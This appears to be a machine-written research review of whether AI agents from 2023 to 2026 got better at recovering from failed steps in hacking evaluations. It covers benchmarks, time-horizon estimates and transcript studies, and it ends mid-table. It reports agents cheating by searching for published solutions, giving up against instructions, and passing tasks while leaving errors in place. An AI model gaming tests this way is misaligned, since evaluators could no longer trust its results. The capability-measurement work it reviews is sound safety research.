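# Have newer AI models become better at recovering from failed steps in hacking tests? Evidence from 2023 to 2026

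## What recovery from a failed step means and how it can be measured

A cyber agent is a language model that works on a security task in a loop, issuing commands and reading their results. Since 2023, government institutes, AI developers and independent researchers have tested such agents on hacking exercises to find out what attackers could do with them. Steps often fail, even in successful attempts. *Coding agents don’t need to be perfect, they need to recover* (2026), by the data company Snorkel AI, reports an average of 2.09 errors in successful runs of command-line coding tasks and 2.71 in failed ones. The outcome therefore depends a lot on what the agent does after an error. Newer models score far higher on hacking tests than older ones, but a score can rise because the agent recovers more often or because fewer of its steps fail.

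### From error message to recovery

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, uses a typical version of the loop. Software around the model, called the harness, gives it tools, passes it results and manages its memory. The harness first sends the model a description of its role and the task. The model replies with hidden reasoning, a visible comment, a tool call (such as a command for a Linux machine), or a mixture of these. The harness runs the command and adds the output to the conversation, which the model reads again before its next reply. In the Institute's set-up, the model can no longer see its earlier hidden reasoning at this point, so by the next turn it has lost any diagnosis that it didn't write into a comment or a command. The loop stops when the agent solves the task, when the conversation becomes too long for the model to read at once, or when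 the attempt uses up its token budget, the total text that the model may process (a token is a word or part of one). The full log of messages, commands and results is called the transcript.

From here on, recovery means the whole sequence from noticing a failed step to repairing it or switching to an approach that works, without human help. Suppose the agent has to read a file inside a compressed archive, and its command to unpack the archive returns an error because the machine has no program of that name. The agent must first notice the failure, which in practice means that its next comment or command treats the result as a problem. It must then diagnose the cause, which may be a misspelled name or a missing program. It can repair the step by correcting the spelling, or change approach and unpack the archive with a few lines of Python.

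A failed step is any action that brings the agent no closer to its goal. It may be a technical error, such as calling a program that isn't installed, or a wrong strategy, such as successfully opening an archive that has nothing to do with the task. *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, by Irregular, a company that tests models on hacking work, treats technical failures and strategic dead ends as separate problems. It describes models in late 2025 as much stronger at single commands than at choosing what to try next when an approach fails.

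An error message makes a failure much easier to notice. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, planted faults in the tools of six models working on everyday tasks such as travel booking. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an explicit error, but in only 58.8% when it returned a plausible but wrong value. They also reported problems 26.8% of the time when the call had worked. A wrong value is not quite the same as a wrong strategy, but in both cases no error message appears.

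An agent can also change its next action without recovering. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents on question-answering and programming tasks. In 72% of the runs, the transcript contained evidence against the agents' mistaken belief before the failure. Something flagged a problem in 31%, but no response fully removed it. Typically, the agents made a new plan that kept the old belief, then repeated the same loop in another form. Successful repairs had little chance of appearing in this sample, because it contained only failed runs and the annotation looked for the fault that led to the failure. Still, a reader skimming a transcript could easily mistake a new plan for a recovery.

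Recovery needs to be distinguished from blind repetition and giving up. Blind repetition means issuing the same action again when nothing has changed, though retrying after a timeout is often sensible. After a fault, Kraishan's agents called the same tool at least three times in a row in 12.5% to 22.2% of trials, depending on the fault, but they made three identical calls in a row in fewer than 2%. Counting repeated tools would have overstated the problem roughly tenfold. Giving up means stopping before the budget runs out, for example by declaring the task impossible or asking a user for help. *Reveree* (2026), a study of agents that take compiled programs apart, found that 25% of 852 failed runs ended this way and 50% ran out of budget. One agent, Codex, gave up in 98% of its failures, and an instruction to persist turned only 10% to 15% of those into successes. Stopping early therefore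 lost it some successes, but most of the time it was probably stuck as well.

### The tests and the models

Most of the evidence comes from capture-the-flag tasks and cyber ranges. A capture-the-flag task is a self-contained security exercise that the agent solves by obtaining a hidden string, the flag. A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which an attack needs many linked steps. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* argues for the longer format because short tasks leave no room for errors to accumulate or for a strategy to reach a dead end, so a model can do well on each skill and still fail to chain them. Ranges would therefore be the better place to look for recovery, though they are harder to build and score.

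The models come from several generations. A generation is one of a developer's successive major releases, and a checkpoint is one saved version within a generation. GPT-4, from 2023, is among the earliest models. OpenAI's o1 followed in late 2024, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 in the second half of 2025. By autumn 2026, researchers were testing GPT-6.1-sol. Irregular reports that scores on Cybench, a public benchmark of hacking skill, rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025, with the sharp rise in the second half of 2025.

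Developers made two changes to training over that timeline. First, they trained reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering or acting. The tokens a model uses to think before an action are its extended reasoning, which is separate from the number of actions it takes. Second, they used agentic reinforcement learning, in which a model acts over many steps in an environment and is rewarded for the outcome. Wang and colleagues cite WebRL, a method for training agents that use websites, which creates new exercises from the agent's own failed attempts.

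### Why a final score cannot isolate recovery

A little arithmetic shows the difficulty. Let a step succeed first time with probability p, and let the agent recover from a failed step with probability r. A step then comes right in the end with probability p + (1 − p)r, and a chain of n such steps succeeds with probability

(p + (1 − p)r)ⁿ

Take n = 32, the length of one simulated network attack that testers have used.

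| First-time success, p | Recovery, r | Step comes right in the end | All 32 steps succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 | 3.4% |
| 0.90 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 19.4% |
| 0.90 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 72.5% |
| 0.98 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 72.5% |
| 0.99 | 0 | 0.99 | 72.5% |

An agent that fails one step in ten and never recovers almost never finishes the task. If it recovers from nine in ten of those failures, it finishes nearly three times in four. An agent that fails only one step in a hundred but never recovers finishes just as often. If p is the chance that a step succeeds at first and r is the chance of recovering when it doesn't, a step stays failed with probability (1 − p)(1 − r). Only this product affects the final score, so halving the number of failures has the same effect as halving the share left unrepaired. A rise in the score from 3% to 73% between two generations could therefore happen with a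 large improvement in recovery or without any.

The model assumes that all steps are equally hard and independent, so a failure at step 5 does not affect step 6. It also assumes that recovery uses none of the budget, though in real tests every repair uses some. The independence assumption looks doubtful. Wang and colleagues cite a coding study in which GPT-4's edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Harder tasks could explain some of that gap, since they make both the first failure and the next one more likely. Wang and colleagues also cite an experiment that avoids this objection, in which planting wrong outputs in an AI model's history made its later answers less accurate. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports a similar pattern over whole tasks. One AI model had a 75.8% success rate on short tasks. If steps were independent, its rate on tasks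 roughly four times as long would have been about 33%, but it was 22.2%.

Other data show the opposite pattern. In Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that agents face a constant risk of failure per unit of task length. An agent's 50% time horizon (the length of task, in human expert time, that it completes half the time) would then work like the half-life of a radioactive atom. Ord abandoned the idea in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after an analysis by Gus Hamilton found that the risk falls as tasks get longer for every model examined. It is unclear how to reconcile this with *Beyond pass@1*. The task sets differ, and a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce a falling average risk even if the risk within each task never changes. Hamilton also found that newer models mostly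 had a lower risk at every length, with little change in the shape of the curve. In the simple model, either better recovery or fewer failures would produce this result.

So the formula is a poor forecasting tool. Its use is to show what a study has to measure apart from the final score.

### Four measures, from most to least direct

The most direct way to measure recovery is to start different models from the same failed state, which removes differences in how often and how badly each model fails. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) collected 129 errors that agents had made on their own in customer-service and app-handling tasks, saved the state just after each error, and had 12 models continue from there. It scored whether a model repaired the error separately from whether it completed the task. The best model, GPT-6.1-sol, completed 16% of recoveries unaided and 27% with repair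 guidance. In one of the three task collections, 40 of the 84 runs that passed the task had left the original error in place.

These rates don't transfer to hacking, though a hacking test could use the same design. Fifteen of the errors were provably impossible to fix, and some tasks also required the agent to tell the user about its mistake. An agent looking for a flag, by contrast, can abandon a dead end without cleaning it up and still count as having recovered.

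Letta's *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025), a post by a company that builds agents, used a rougher version on command-line tasks. Letta kept a weak model's failed runs and had stronger models continue from where they ended. Claude 4 Sonnet, which had the highest score from a clean start (34.8%), fell to third place, while GPT-5, which had scored 20.2% from a clean start, came first. The average score fell from 26.3% to 11.2%, though part of that drop may be because the tasks a weak model fails are likely to be harder. The change in ranking suggests that recovery does not simply follow from general ability.

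A similar design runs each task twice, with and without a planted fault. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) used this design and counted recovery only where the agent had completed the fault-free run. Two small open models completed 83.5% of the fault-free runs, and in those cases they recovered from the fault 46.7% of the time. Pairing the runs keeps failures due to inability to do the task out of the recovery rate, as the formula also requires for r.

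Another way to measure recovery is to code transcripts, marking where each error begins, whether the agent notices it and whether it recovers. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) did this for 1,403 errors in desktop and web tasks. On the desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 45.6% of its errors and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 65.9%. The gap stayed at about 20 points on tasks where both had made errors. This is the clearest comparison of generations among these studies, and it suggests that recovery improved. But the newer model also made fewer errors, 343 in 339 runs against 588 in 304, so both quantities in the formula changed. Each model also faced only its own errors, and those of Sonnet 4.5 may have been easier or harder to recover from.

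A second weakness of transcript coding is that coders must partly guess whether the model noticed its error. Of the 725 errors that Duan and colleagues saw repaired, 172 had no visible moment of recognition. Snorkel AI compared successful and failed runs, found that they recovered from 95.0% and 73.5% of errors respectively, and concluded that recovery is what separates them. That conclusion is partly circular, because an error the model cannot repair is often the reason a run counts as failed.

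Partial progress is an even less direct measure of recovery. A tester can count how many steps of a simulated attack an agent reached, or use a checklist, as *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does for engineering assignments. This distinguishes an agent that stalls at the second step from one that stalls at the thirtieth, but it doesn't show why either stalled. An agent that failed a step and recovered also gets the same credit as one that reached the same point without failing.

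Final success comes last, for the reason given in the table. Most studies report it because a harness can check a flag automatically, while reading thousands of transcripts takes a lot of work.

### What each explanation predicts

Suppose recovery has improved. Three causes are on offer, and each should leave different traces.

If longer reasoning is the cause, then giving the same model more tokens to think with, from the same failed state, should raise r. The gain should be largest where the transcript already contains the clue and the agent has to work out what it means, because a missing fact is harder to supply by thinking. In a discouraging early test outside security, Kraishan compared three reasoning models with non-reasoning models from the same families. The reasoning models noticed faults less often (by 9.3 percentage points), changed their next action more often (by 10.4 points)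 and recovered about equally well. Three pairs with a small thinking allowance of 2,048 tokens can't settle whether longer reasoning helps, but they do show that more changes of plan need not mean more recovery.

If agentic reinforcement learning improves recovery by changing a model's habits, the change should carry over to tasks with no security content. The model should repeat itself less, give up less often and make better use of a long budget, even when it has little room to think before each action. The cleanest test would compare checkpoints of one model before and after the training. There is some reason to expect an effect, since Kraishan cites a project, PALADIN, in which training on runs with planted tool errors raised recovery from 23.75% to 89.86%. An agent rewarded for outcomes might also learn to finish without cleaning up after a failed step, because the reward does not depend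 on the repair.

Security knowledge, meaning what a model already knows about systems, tools and weaknesses before a task begins, should mainly affect p, because a model that knows the right command fails less often. It should also raise r, but mostly for failures whose repair depends on a specialist fact, such as which other tool does the same job. The advantage should therefore shrink on ordinary office or coding tasks, and giving an older model the missing fact should close much of the gap. Something similar happened in an experiment by Dokme and colleagues. The share of corrected errors stayed at about 2% when models were told that they had made an error, or where it was, but rose to 11% when they were given a description of the error and a way to fix it. However, this guidance included a diagnosis as well as facts, so the result could also support the explanation based on longer reasoning.

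Comparisons between model generations rarely separate these causes, because developers change all of them at once and testers often change the harness too. On Irregular's hardest private tasks, the success rate rose from near zero in mid-2025 to roughly 60% by late autumn. Irregular attributes the rise to better reasoning, better training data and changes in the software around the models.

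## Fixed sets of hacking tasks repeated on successive models

The easiest way to compare model generations is to run each new model on the same set of tasks. Scores on the best-known sets have risen steeply since 2023, in one case to 100%. Whether these gains reflect better recovery from failed steps depends on why the early models failed and on what else changed besides the models.

### Baselines from 2023 and 2024

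In *PentestGPT*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2023) ran one of the early systematic tests, trying GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard on 13 practice machines from two hacking-training sites. They split the break-ins into 182 sub-tasks. The models couldn't issue commands themselves, so a certified human tester typed in whatever the model proposed and reported the result back. GPT-4 fully broke into five machines and completed 95 sub-tasks, while Bard broke into two machines and GPT-3.5 into one. The testers were told not to correct even obvious mistakes, except that they adjusted commands that would have worked in an older version of a tool, so a human fixed a few of the technical failures.

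Deng and colleagues also identified 285 causes of failure across 195 failed trials. The most common, with 74, was that the model had lost track of earlier results. Wrong or invented commands accounted for 55 and deadlocks for 45. The models could read only a limited amount of text at once, so they lost early findings as the conversation grew. They also tended to stay with whatever they had worked on last until they had exhausted it. Poor memory probably explains some of the apparent weakness at recovery in 2023, because an agent may notice that a step has failed but have forgotten the alternatives.

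Deng and colleagues addressed this problem without changing the models. They built a harness in which one session of the model kept a written tree of tasks, marked as completed, failed or still to do, while other sessions wrote the commands and condensed the output. With this harness, GPT-4 completed 58.6% more sub-tasks than on its own. The harness changed several things at once, so the gain isn't all due to the written tree. But it shows that a later score can rise because of better software around a model of the same ability.

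A year later, Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) published *Cybench*, which became a common public test. It consists of 40 capture-the-flag tasks from four competitions held between 2022 and 2024. They measured each task's difficulty by the time the first human team took to solve it in the competition, which ranged from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours. The agent works on a Linux machine with security tools and scores 1 if it obtains the flag and 0 if it doesn't.

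Agents had little room to recover from failed steps. An agent had one attempt and 15 actions, and its memory held only the task description and its last three replies with their results. Each reply had to include a reflection on the latest result, a plan and a log of past actions. An agent that hit a dead end at its fourth action could no longer see that result at its eighth, unless it had kept a note in the log.

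Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 17.5% of the tasks, GPT-4o 12.5%, and Claude 3 Opus and o1-preview 10% each. Each task is worth 2.5 points, so these gaps amount to only a few tasks. Without hints, no model solved a task that had taken the first human team more than 11 minutes. The only reasoning model of the eight, o1-preview, did no better than Claude 3 Opus, although Zhang and colleagues allowed it about 16 times as much output per reply (it often returned nothing under the normal limit). In a variant where the agent wrote only commands, without the reflection, plan and log, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved one fewer task over three attempts and GPT-4o two fewer, so making these 2024 models comment on every result apparently turned few failed attempts into successes.

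### The climb to the ceiling

According to Irregular, most models scored below 25% on Cybench through late 2024. In spring 2025, o3-mini, an early reasoning model, still led a Princeton leaderboard with 25%. Most of the rise to 82% on Cybench came in the second half of 2025, when scores on Irregular's private hard tasks also rose to roughly 60%.

Anthropic no longer considers Cybench informative about its best models. In April 2026, it reported in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the report a developer publishes with a new model) that the model solved every task in all ten attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 had also reached 100%, and Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 89%. Anthropic used 35 of the 40 tasks, and it warned that its figures may not match older ones because its graders had marked some correct solutions as wrong. Earlier charts therefore counted some correct solutions as failures.

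The public solutions are a bigger worry, because newer models could have seen them in training. Zhang and colleagues chose recent competitions to avoid this, and nearly half of the tasks appeared after the training data of all but one of their models ended. Those dates don't protect against the problem for models trained in 2025. The effect could be large. Zhang and colleagues cite a set of university-level tasks on which Claude 3 beat the median human score in the 2022 finals but scored nothing in the 2023 finals, which came after its training data ended. In the formula given earlier, having seen the solution raises p, the chance of getting a step right first time, so a model can do better without being any better at recovering from failed steps.

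Leaked answers can't explain the whole rise, however. Irregular keeps its hard tasks private and designs them to avoid overlap with public ones, and scores on them rose just as steeply. GPT-5 also did well in live competitions, where the tasks are new to everyone. In *GPT-5 at CTFs*, Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025) entered it in three. It came 25th of 368 teams in the hardest, one place behind a team ranked third in the world, and finished ahead of about 90% of teams in the other two.

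Reworr and colleagues write that when ChatGPT produced a wrong solution in these competitions, it fixed the solution in one try after they showed it the error message. ChatGPT had human help with these repairs, since a person ran the solution and gave it the error. Reworr and colleagues don't say how many such cases there were, and no older model was tested in the same competitions, so there is nothing to compare the repairs with.

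The 60% figure for the private hard tasks is out of date, since it comes from autumn 2025, before Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collects more recent scores for CyScenarioBench, Irregular's longer test: 0% for Gemini 3 Pro, 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8, 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 36.7% for Mythos 5. Models evidently still have room to improve on long tasks.

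According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 looked about equal in the spring of 2026 partly because scores on many of the tests then in use were close to the maximum. Some testers had also used an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which was about as good as GPT-5.5. Epoch AI then combined about fifteen security tests, including newer and harder ones, into a single index. On that index, the released version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Score ceilings are an even bigger problem for studying recovery, because agents that all score 100% may have repaired very different numbers of failed steps.

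### How AISI measures time horizons

Evaluators can learn more from a fixed set of tasks by taking the length of the tasks into account. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) does this with a suite of self-contained security tasks and explains the procedure in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

AISI labels each task with the time a human expert would need. It timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relies on expert estimates for the rest. It then runs the models through a simple harness, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and records how often each one succeeds. Models tend to succeed less often on longer tasks, so AISI can estimate the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. This length, called the model's time horizon, is 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI then fits an exponential curve to the time horizons of the most capable model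 at each date. Its main result is the time the curve takes to double.

The approach comes from METR, a research non-profit that measures time horizons mainly on software tasks. Peters (2025), in *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, applied METR's version to hacking and gives the curve that relates success to task length:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − β)))

Here θ is the model's ability, β is the task's difficulty, with the logarithm of the human time as a proxy, and a determines how quickly success falls as tasks get harder. The 50% horizon is the task length at which β equals θ. For 80%, β must be about 1.39/a lower than θ, so the 80% horizon is always shorter. The equation represents the model only through its ability and the slope, and has no separate term for recovery.

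In November 2025, AISI estimated that horizons were doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for the period since reasoning models appeared in late 2024. Horizons grow almost threefold a year at the first rate and nearly sixfold at the second. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends, and AISI couldn't tell whether they were an exception or the start of a faster trend.

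One reason is that the suite has too few long tasks. Only six take experts eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth every time too once AISI lifted the token limit. When a model hardly ever fails, AISI can't reliably estimate the task length at which its success rate drops to 80%, and the upper end of the estimate becomes very uncertain. AISI also has few human timings for these six tasks, so their listed lengths may be wrong. To check whether the older trend depended on any one model, AISI left out each in turn and got doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The 4.7-month figure therefore looks fairly solid for the models up to February 2026, at least within this suite.

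AISI deliberately keeps the limit low, at 2.5 million tokens, because success rates without it are too high to calculate a horizon. Recent models gain the most from a higher limit. Recovering from a failed step uses tokens, so an agent that would eventually have recovered counts as a failure if it runs out first. A newer model may therefore have a longer horizon partly because it recovers from the same failures using fewer tokens.

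AISI also groups its tasks by the experience a human would need, with the top group requiring ten or more years in security. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* states that no model could complete any of these expert tasks before April 2025, and that Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time a year later. The 73% is an average of five runs with up to 50 million tokens each, twenty times the limit used for the horizons. For GPT-5.5, the results on the six longest tasks best indicate its level.

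Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex were the strongest predecessors of these two models in early 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, matched both at every level of difficulty about four months later. The comparison uses 70 tasks, only eight of them at expert level, so a single expert task changes the expert-level score by 12.5 percentage points. Now that models solve nearly all the tasks in the narrow suite, AISI has turned to harder simulated networks, most recently in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

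### Two estimates from outside government

Peters, a software engineer working alone, combined four existing public sets with a new one of very short tasks, covering tasks that take people from half a second to 25 hours. Peters then ran models released between 2019 and mid-2025 on them. The 50% horizon doubled roughly every five months and was about six minutes for the best models. The doubling time is close to the one AISI later found, although Peters's methods were much rougher. Most of the human times were estimates made with an AI model's help. Many of the tasks were almost certainly in the models' training data, and Peters caught models searching the web for published solutions several times. Each model also had only one attempt per task. Peters (2025) lists this among the study's clear limitations in *Extending cyber task horizons* and announces an extension with Jack Payne.

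Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, published a similar study in 2026 with ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex reached a 50% horizon of about three hours with a two-million-token budget.

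| Test | Limit on each attempt | Source of human times | Result for the best models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2024 | 15 actions | First team to solve the task | Nothing above 11 minutes |
| Peters, mid-2025 | 15 or 25 tool calls | Mostly AI-assisted estimates | 50% success at 6 minutes |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | 2 million tokens | Study with ten experts | 50% success at about 3 hours |
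| AISI, 2026 | 2.5 million tokens | Over a third timed, the rest expert estimates | Six tasks of 8 hours or more solved every time |

The doubling times agree reasonably well, but the horizons differ thirtyfold, from six minutes to three hours. The best model in the study by Peters came out in April 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and a doubling time of 5.7 months gives only a three- to fourfold increase over those ten months. Most of the remaining difference presumably comes from the measurement, as Peters suspected at the time. The only real human times in that study were those of the first team to solve each task, which are shorter than an ordinary expert's, and Peters used them as a guide when estimating the others. A failed step and its repair also use at least two of the 25 tool calls allowed, so the same model, recovering equally well, would look much worse under that limit than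 with two million tokens.

So a horizon from one study can't serve as the "before" for another study's "after". Comparisons within a single study are safer.

### What the curves imply about recovery

Even within one study, the simple formula shows that a doubling time reveals little. The share of steps that stay failed is f = (1 − p)(1 − r). An agent completes a task of n steps with probability (1 − f)ⁿ, which is 80% when n is about 0.22/f. Halving f therefore doubles the length of task that the agent can complete with 80% success, if the number of steps is proportional to the time a human needs.

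At a doubling time of 4.7 months, f must have fallen by a factor of about nine between late 2024 and February 2026. For illustration, suppose an agent started with p = 0.90 and r = 0.50. To produce that fall, r would have to rise to 0.94 if only recovery improved, or p to 0.99 if only first attempts improved. Cutting both failure rates to a third would also produce it, giving p = 0.97 and r = 0.83. AISI's curve would be the same in all three cases, though the mixed one is the most natural guess.

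The timing gives only limited support to the idea that reasoning models drove the gains. The doubling time of 4.7 months covers exactly the period since those models appeared, and they should be better at working out why a step failed. But o1-preview, the first of them, scored no higher on Cybench than a non-reasoning model, and the fastest gains came more than half a year later. By then developers had also changed their training data and expanded agent training, and testers had better harnesses.

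The steepness of the rise is also weak evidence about how recovery changed. If a task has 30 steps and the share of steps that an agent fails and never recovers from halves at regular intervals, from 20% to 10%, 5% and 2.5%, the success rate rises from 0.1% to 4%, 21% and 47%. On a chart this looks like a sudden breakthrough after a long standstill, although the share of unrecovered failures halved each time. Irregular's hard tasks could have stayed near zero until mid-2025 while recovery was improving all along.

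In Anthropic's test, Mythos Preview solved every Cybench task it was given with extended reasoning switched off, which is some evidence that longer reasoning isn't the whole explanation. But the model could still reason, because it had a tool for writing out thoughts between actions, and by 2026 these tasks may have been too easy for it to need much reasoning.

AISI calculates that METR's 80% horizons on software tasks have doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, close to the 4.7 months for security tasks. If better security knowledge were the main cause of progress on security tasks, that progress would probably be faster than progress in ordinary programming. The similar pace suggests a more general cause, such as reasoning or agent training. This evidence is weak, because hacking tasks involve a lot of programming and a model can learn about both fields from the same new data.

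A retest at RAND, a research organisation, shows how much a change of set-up can distort a comparison. In the first study, people who worked on hacking challenges with the help of 2025 models gained no statistically significant benefit and almost never solved the harder challenges. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6 running as agents. The agents solved each capture-the-flag challenge in under an hour. These models were newer, but they could also run a command, read the error and try again without waiting for a person. That change of set-up alone could have made recovery much more frequent.

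Few of these studies comment directly on recovery. Irregular considered late-2025 models poor strategists but said they could sometimes get out of straightforward dead ends, especially with a simple harness and feedback. It gave no count to support this judgement.

In a test described in its system card, Anthropic gave three models a fixed collection of known, since-patched browser flaws and asked them to turn any of these into a working attack. Mythos Preview almost always succeeded through the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed those two, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better than before, even though it had fewer options. Based on a few transcripts, Anthropic suspects that Sonnet 4.6 had also recognised the two flaws as the most promising but couldn't make them work, and explored the others properly only after the two were removed. If so, this 2026 model had the same trouble abandoning an unproductive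 approach that Deng and colleagues saw in 2023, and part of Mythos Preview's lead came from its ability to exploit the two flaws on which Sonnet 4.6 got stuck.

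## What transcripts show models doing after a failure

Anthropic drew on only a few transcripts, whereas AISI analysed 6,390 from nine models in a study published in October 2025. The study provides good evidence that newer models gave up less often, but much less evidence about whether they recovered, because AISI was mainly looking for faults in its own tests. Several 2026 studies examine failed attempts more closely, with newer agents but much smaller samples.

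### How AISI analysed 6,390 transcripts

Two developers released the nine models between February 2024 and May 2025. AISI did not name the models but labelled one developer's A1 to A4 and the other's B1 to B5, in order of release. Each model made ten attempts at each of 71 private capture-the-flag tasks, ranging from novice to expert level. The newest models, A4 and B5, each solved 55% of the tasks at least once, two to four times as many as the models from early 2024.

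All nine ran in the AISI harness described at the start, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. They had five tools: one for shell commands, one for Python, two for taking compiled programs apart and one for submitting a flag. They could submit any number of flags.

An agent in this test could not end an attempt by giving up. Whenever it replied without calling a tool, the harness inserted a message telling it to carry on and use its own judgement. The initial instructions also told it to work without user input and to be tenacious. A model that stopped working was therefore ignoring repeated instructions to continue.

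AISI staff first read a sample of failed transcripts from ten tasks and noted anything striking. They then used programs to count the messages, tool calls and tokens in the full set. They also had another model, GPT-4.1, read each of the agents' visible comments separately and mark whether it contained a particular statement, for example that the task could not be solved with the information provided. This gave more reliable results than labelling whole transcripts at once, which they had tried earlier. For failed attempts, GPT-4.1 labelled only ten transcripts per model, and AISI spot-checked the labels.

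### Giving up became rarer

The models failed in different ways. B1 got into loops, repeating the same tool calls and comments. Over the whole study, 80% of its tool calls were flag submissions, so it seems to have spent much of its effort guessing. A1 declared that it had exhausted every approach, and one of its resignation messages begins "My dearest friend, after much deep reflection and careful consideration". B2 and B3 became wordy and less coherent as an attempt went on. A1, B2 and B3 also tended to stop working after an initial effort and then call the task impossible, ask the user for help, tell the user what to do, or summarise their progress. A4 wavered between approaches.

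AISI checked these impressions by plotting activity over time for ten tasks that no model had solved. Each attempt is a row of cells, one for each of its first 300 messages. Darker cells mark longer comments in one version of the plot and longer shell or Python commands in the other. For A1, B2 and B3, long comments became more common as the attempt went on and left gaps in the rows of commands, because the agents had started writing about the task instead of working on it.

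The labels are consistent with this. On the ten unsolved tasks, 20% to 60% of messages for B1, B2 and B3 contained a statement that the task could not be solved, a request for more information, or instructions for the user, compared with a negligible share for A4 and B5.

B5's low score is weak evidence that it kept working. More than three-quarters of its comments were empty, and AISI had instructed GPT-4.1 to mark an empty message as not containing the statement, so B5 would have scored low whatever it was doing. Its tool calls are somewhat better evidence, since it called a tool more often than B1, B2 and B3, which did so in fewer than 75% of their messages. A4 called a tool in nearly every message, so its low score probably means that it kept working.

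An agent that gives up cannot recover from its last failed step, so the newer models, which gave up less often, had more chances to recover than the older ones. Their transcripts with fewer than 100 messages were mostly successes, while longer ones were mostly failures. Each action takes about two messages, one for the command and one for the result, so these models usually solved a task within about 50 actions or not at all. Late recoveries therefore seem to have been uncommon, although the short transcripts may well contain quick ones.

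### Persistence with hardly any extended reasoning

Four of the nine were reasoning models: A3, A4, B4 and B5. AISI set their reasoning to "high" and allowed up to 4,096 reasoning tokens per message. B4 and B5 used about as many tokens for reasoning as for visible output, while A3 and A4 used hardly any for reasoning.

A2 and A4 count against the idea that longer reasoning made newer models persistent. A4 almost never gave up, although it barely used its extended reasoning. A2 was not a reasoning model, yet it already called a tool in nearly every message, and AISI's reviewers did not list it among the models that stopped working on tasks. This developer's models apparently became more persistent between A1 and A2, before its first reasoning model. Agentic reinforcement learning would fit that timing, as would simpler training in following instructions and using tools. AISI does not describe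 how the developers trained the models, so we cannot choose between these explanations.

However, a count of reasoning tokens misses some of the reasoning that A2, A3 and A4 did before acting, because they wrote it as comments in Python scripts. The other developer's models also fit the reasoning explanation better, because B5 was a reasoning model that used its allowance and B1 to B3 were not. A fairer test would vary the reasoning setting of a single model.

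### What the labels miss

B4's results partly reflect refusals. In about 30% of its attempts, nearly every message was a version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 usually typed this into the tool for submitting flags, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. AISI concluded that B4 might have solved many more tasks if it had tried them. B5 was also affected, with a warning about the developer's usage policy appearing in 31% of its transcripts. Because refusing a task is different from failing a step, including these attempts in a comparison will make recovery look worse than it was.

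The harness may also have caused some of the older models' trouble. Its messages telling B1, B2 and B3 to continue used up tokens and cluttered the conversation, which could have made their later replies worse. AISI thinks wording these messages differently might have led to more tool calls.

The labels cover few attempts and only the visible comments. GPT-4.1 did not read the hidden reasoning, where a reasoning model would be most likely to diagnose an error. It also labelled each comment without seeing the command before it or the result after it, so it could not connect an error to a repair. AISI did not measure error correction and suggested it for later work. A4's wavering shows why that measurement is needed. An agent that moves from one approach to another may be recovering from dead ends or dropping good approaches too early, and a count of persistent messages would be the same in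 both cases.

### Failure studies from 2026

In the later studies, people or AI judges examine what went wrong in each attempt. Two come from the Japanese company Ricerca Security. *Towards LLM-Resistant Software Protection* (Nishizaka, Fujiwara and colleagues) tested reverse engineering, which means working out what a compiled program does without its source code. *Where Do LLM Agents Fail in Binary Exploitation?* (Fujiwara, Nishizaka and Sugiyama) tested the harder job of turning a flaw in such a program into a working attack. *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) used vulnerable websites. *CyberExplorer* (Rani, Milner and colleagues, 2026) also used vulnerable websites, but put 40 of them on one machine and left the agents to find out which were worth attacking. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026) gave agents partial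 credit for reaching checkpoints on the way to a flag.

| Study | Tasks | Models | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
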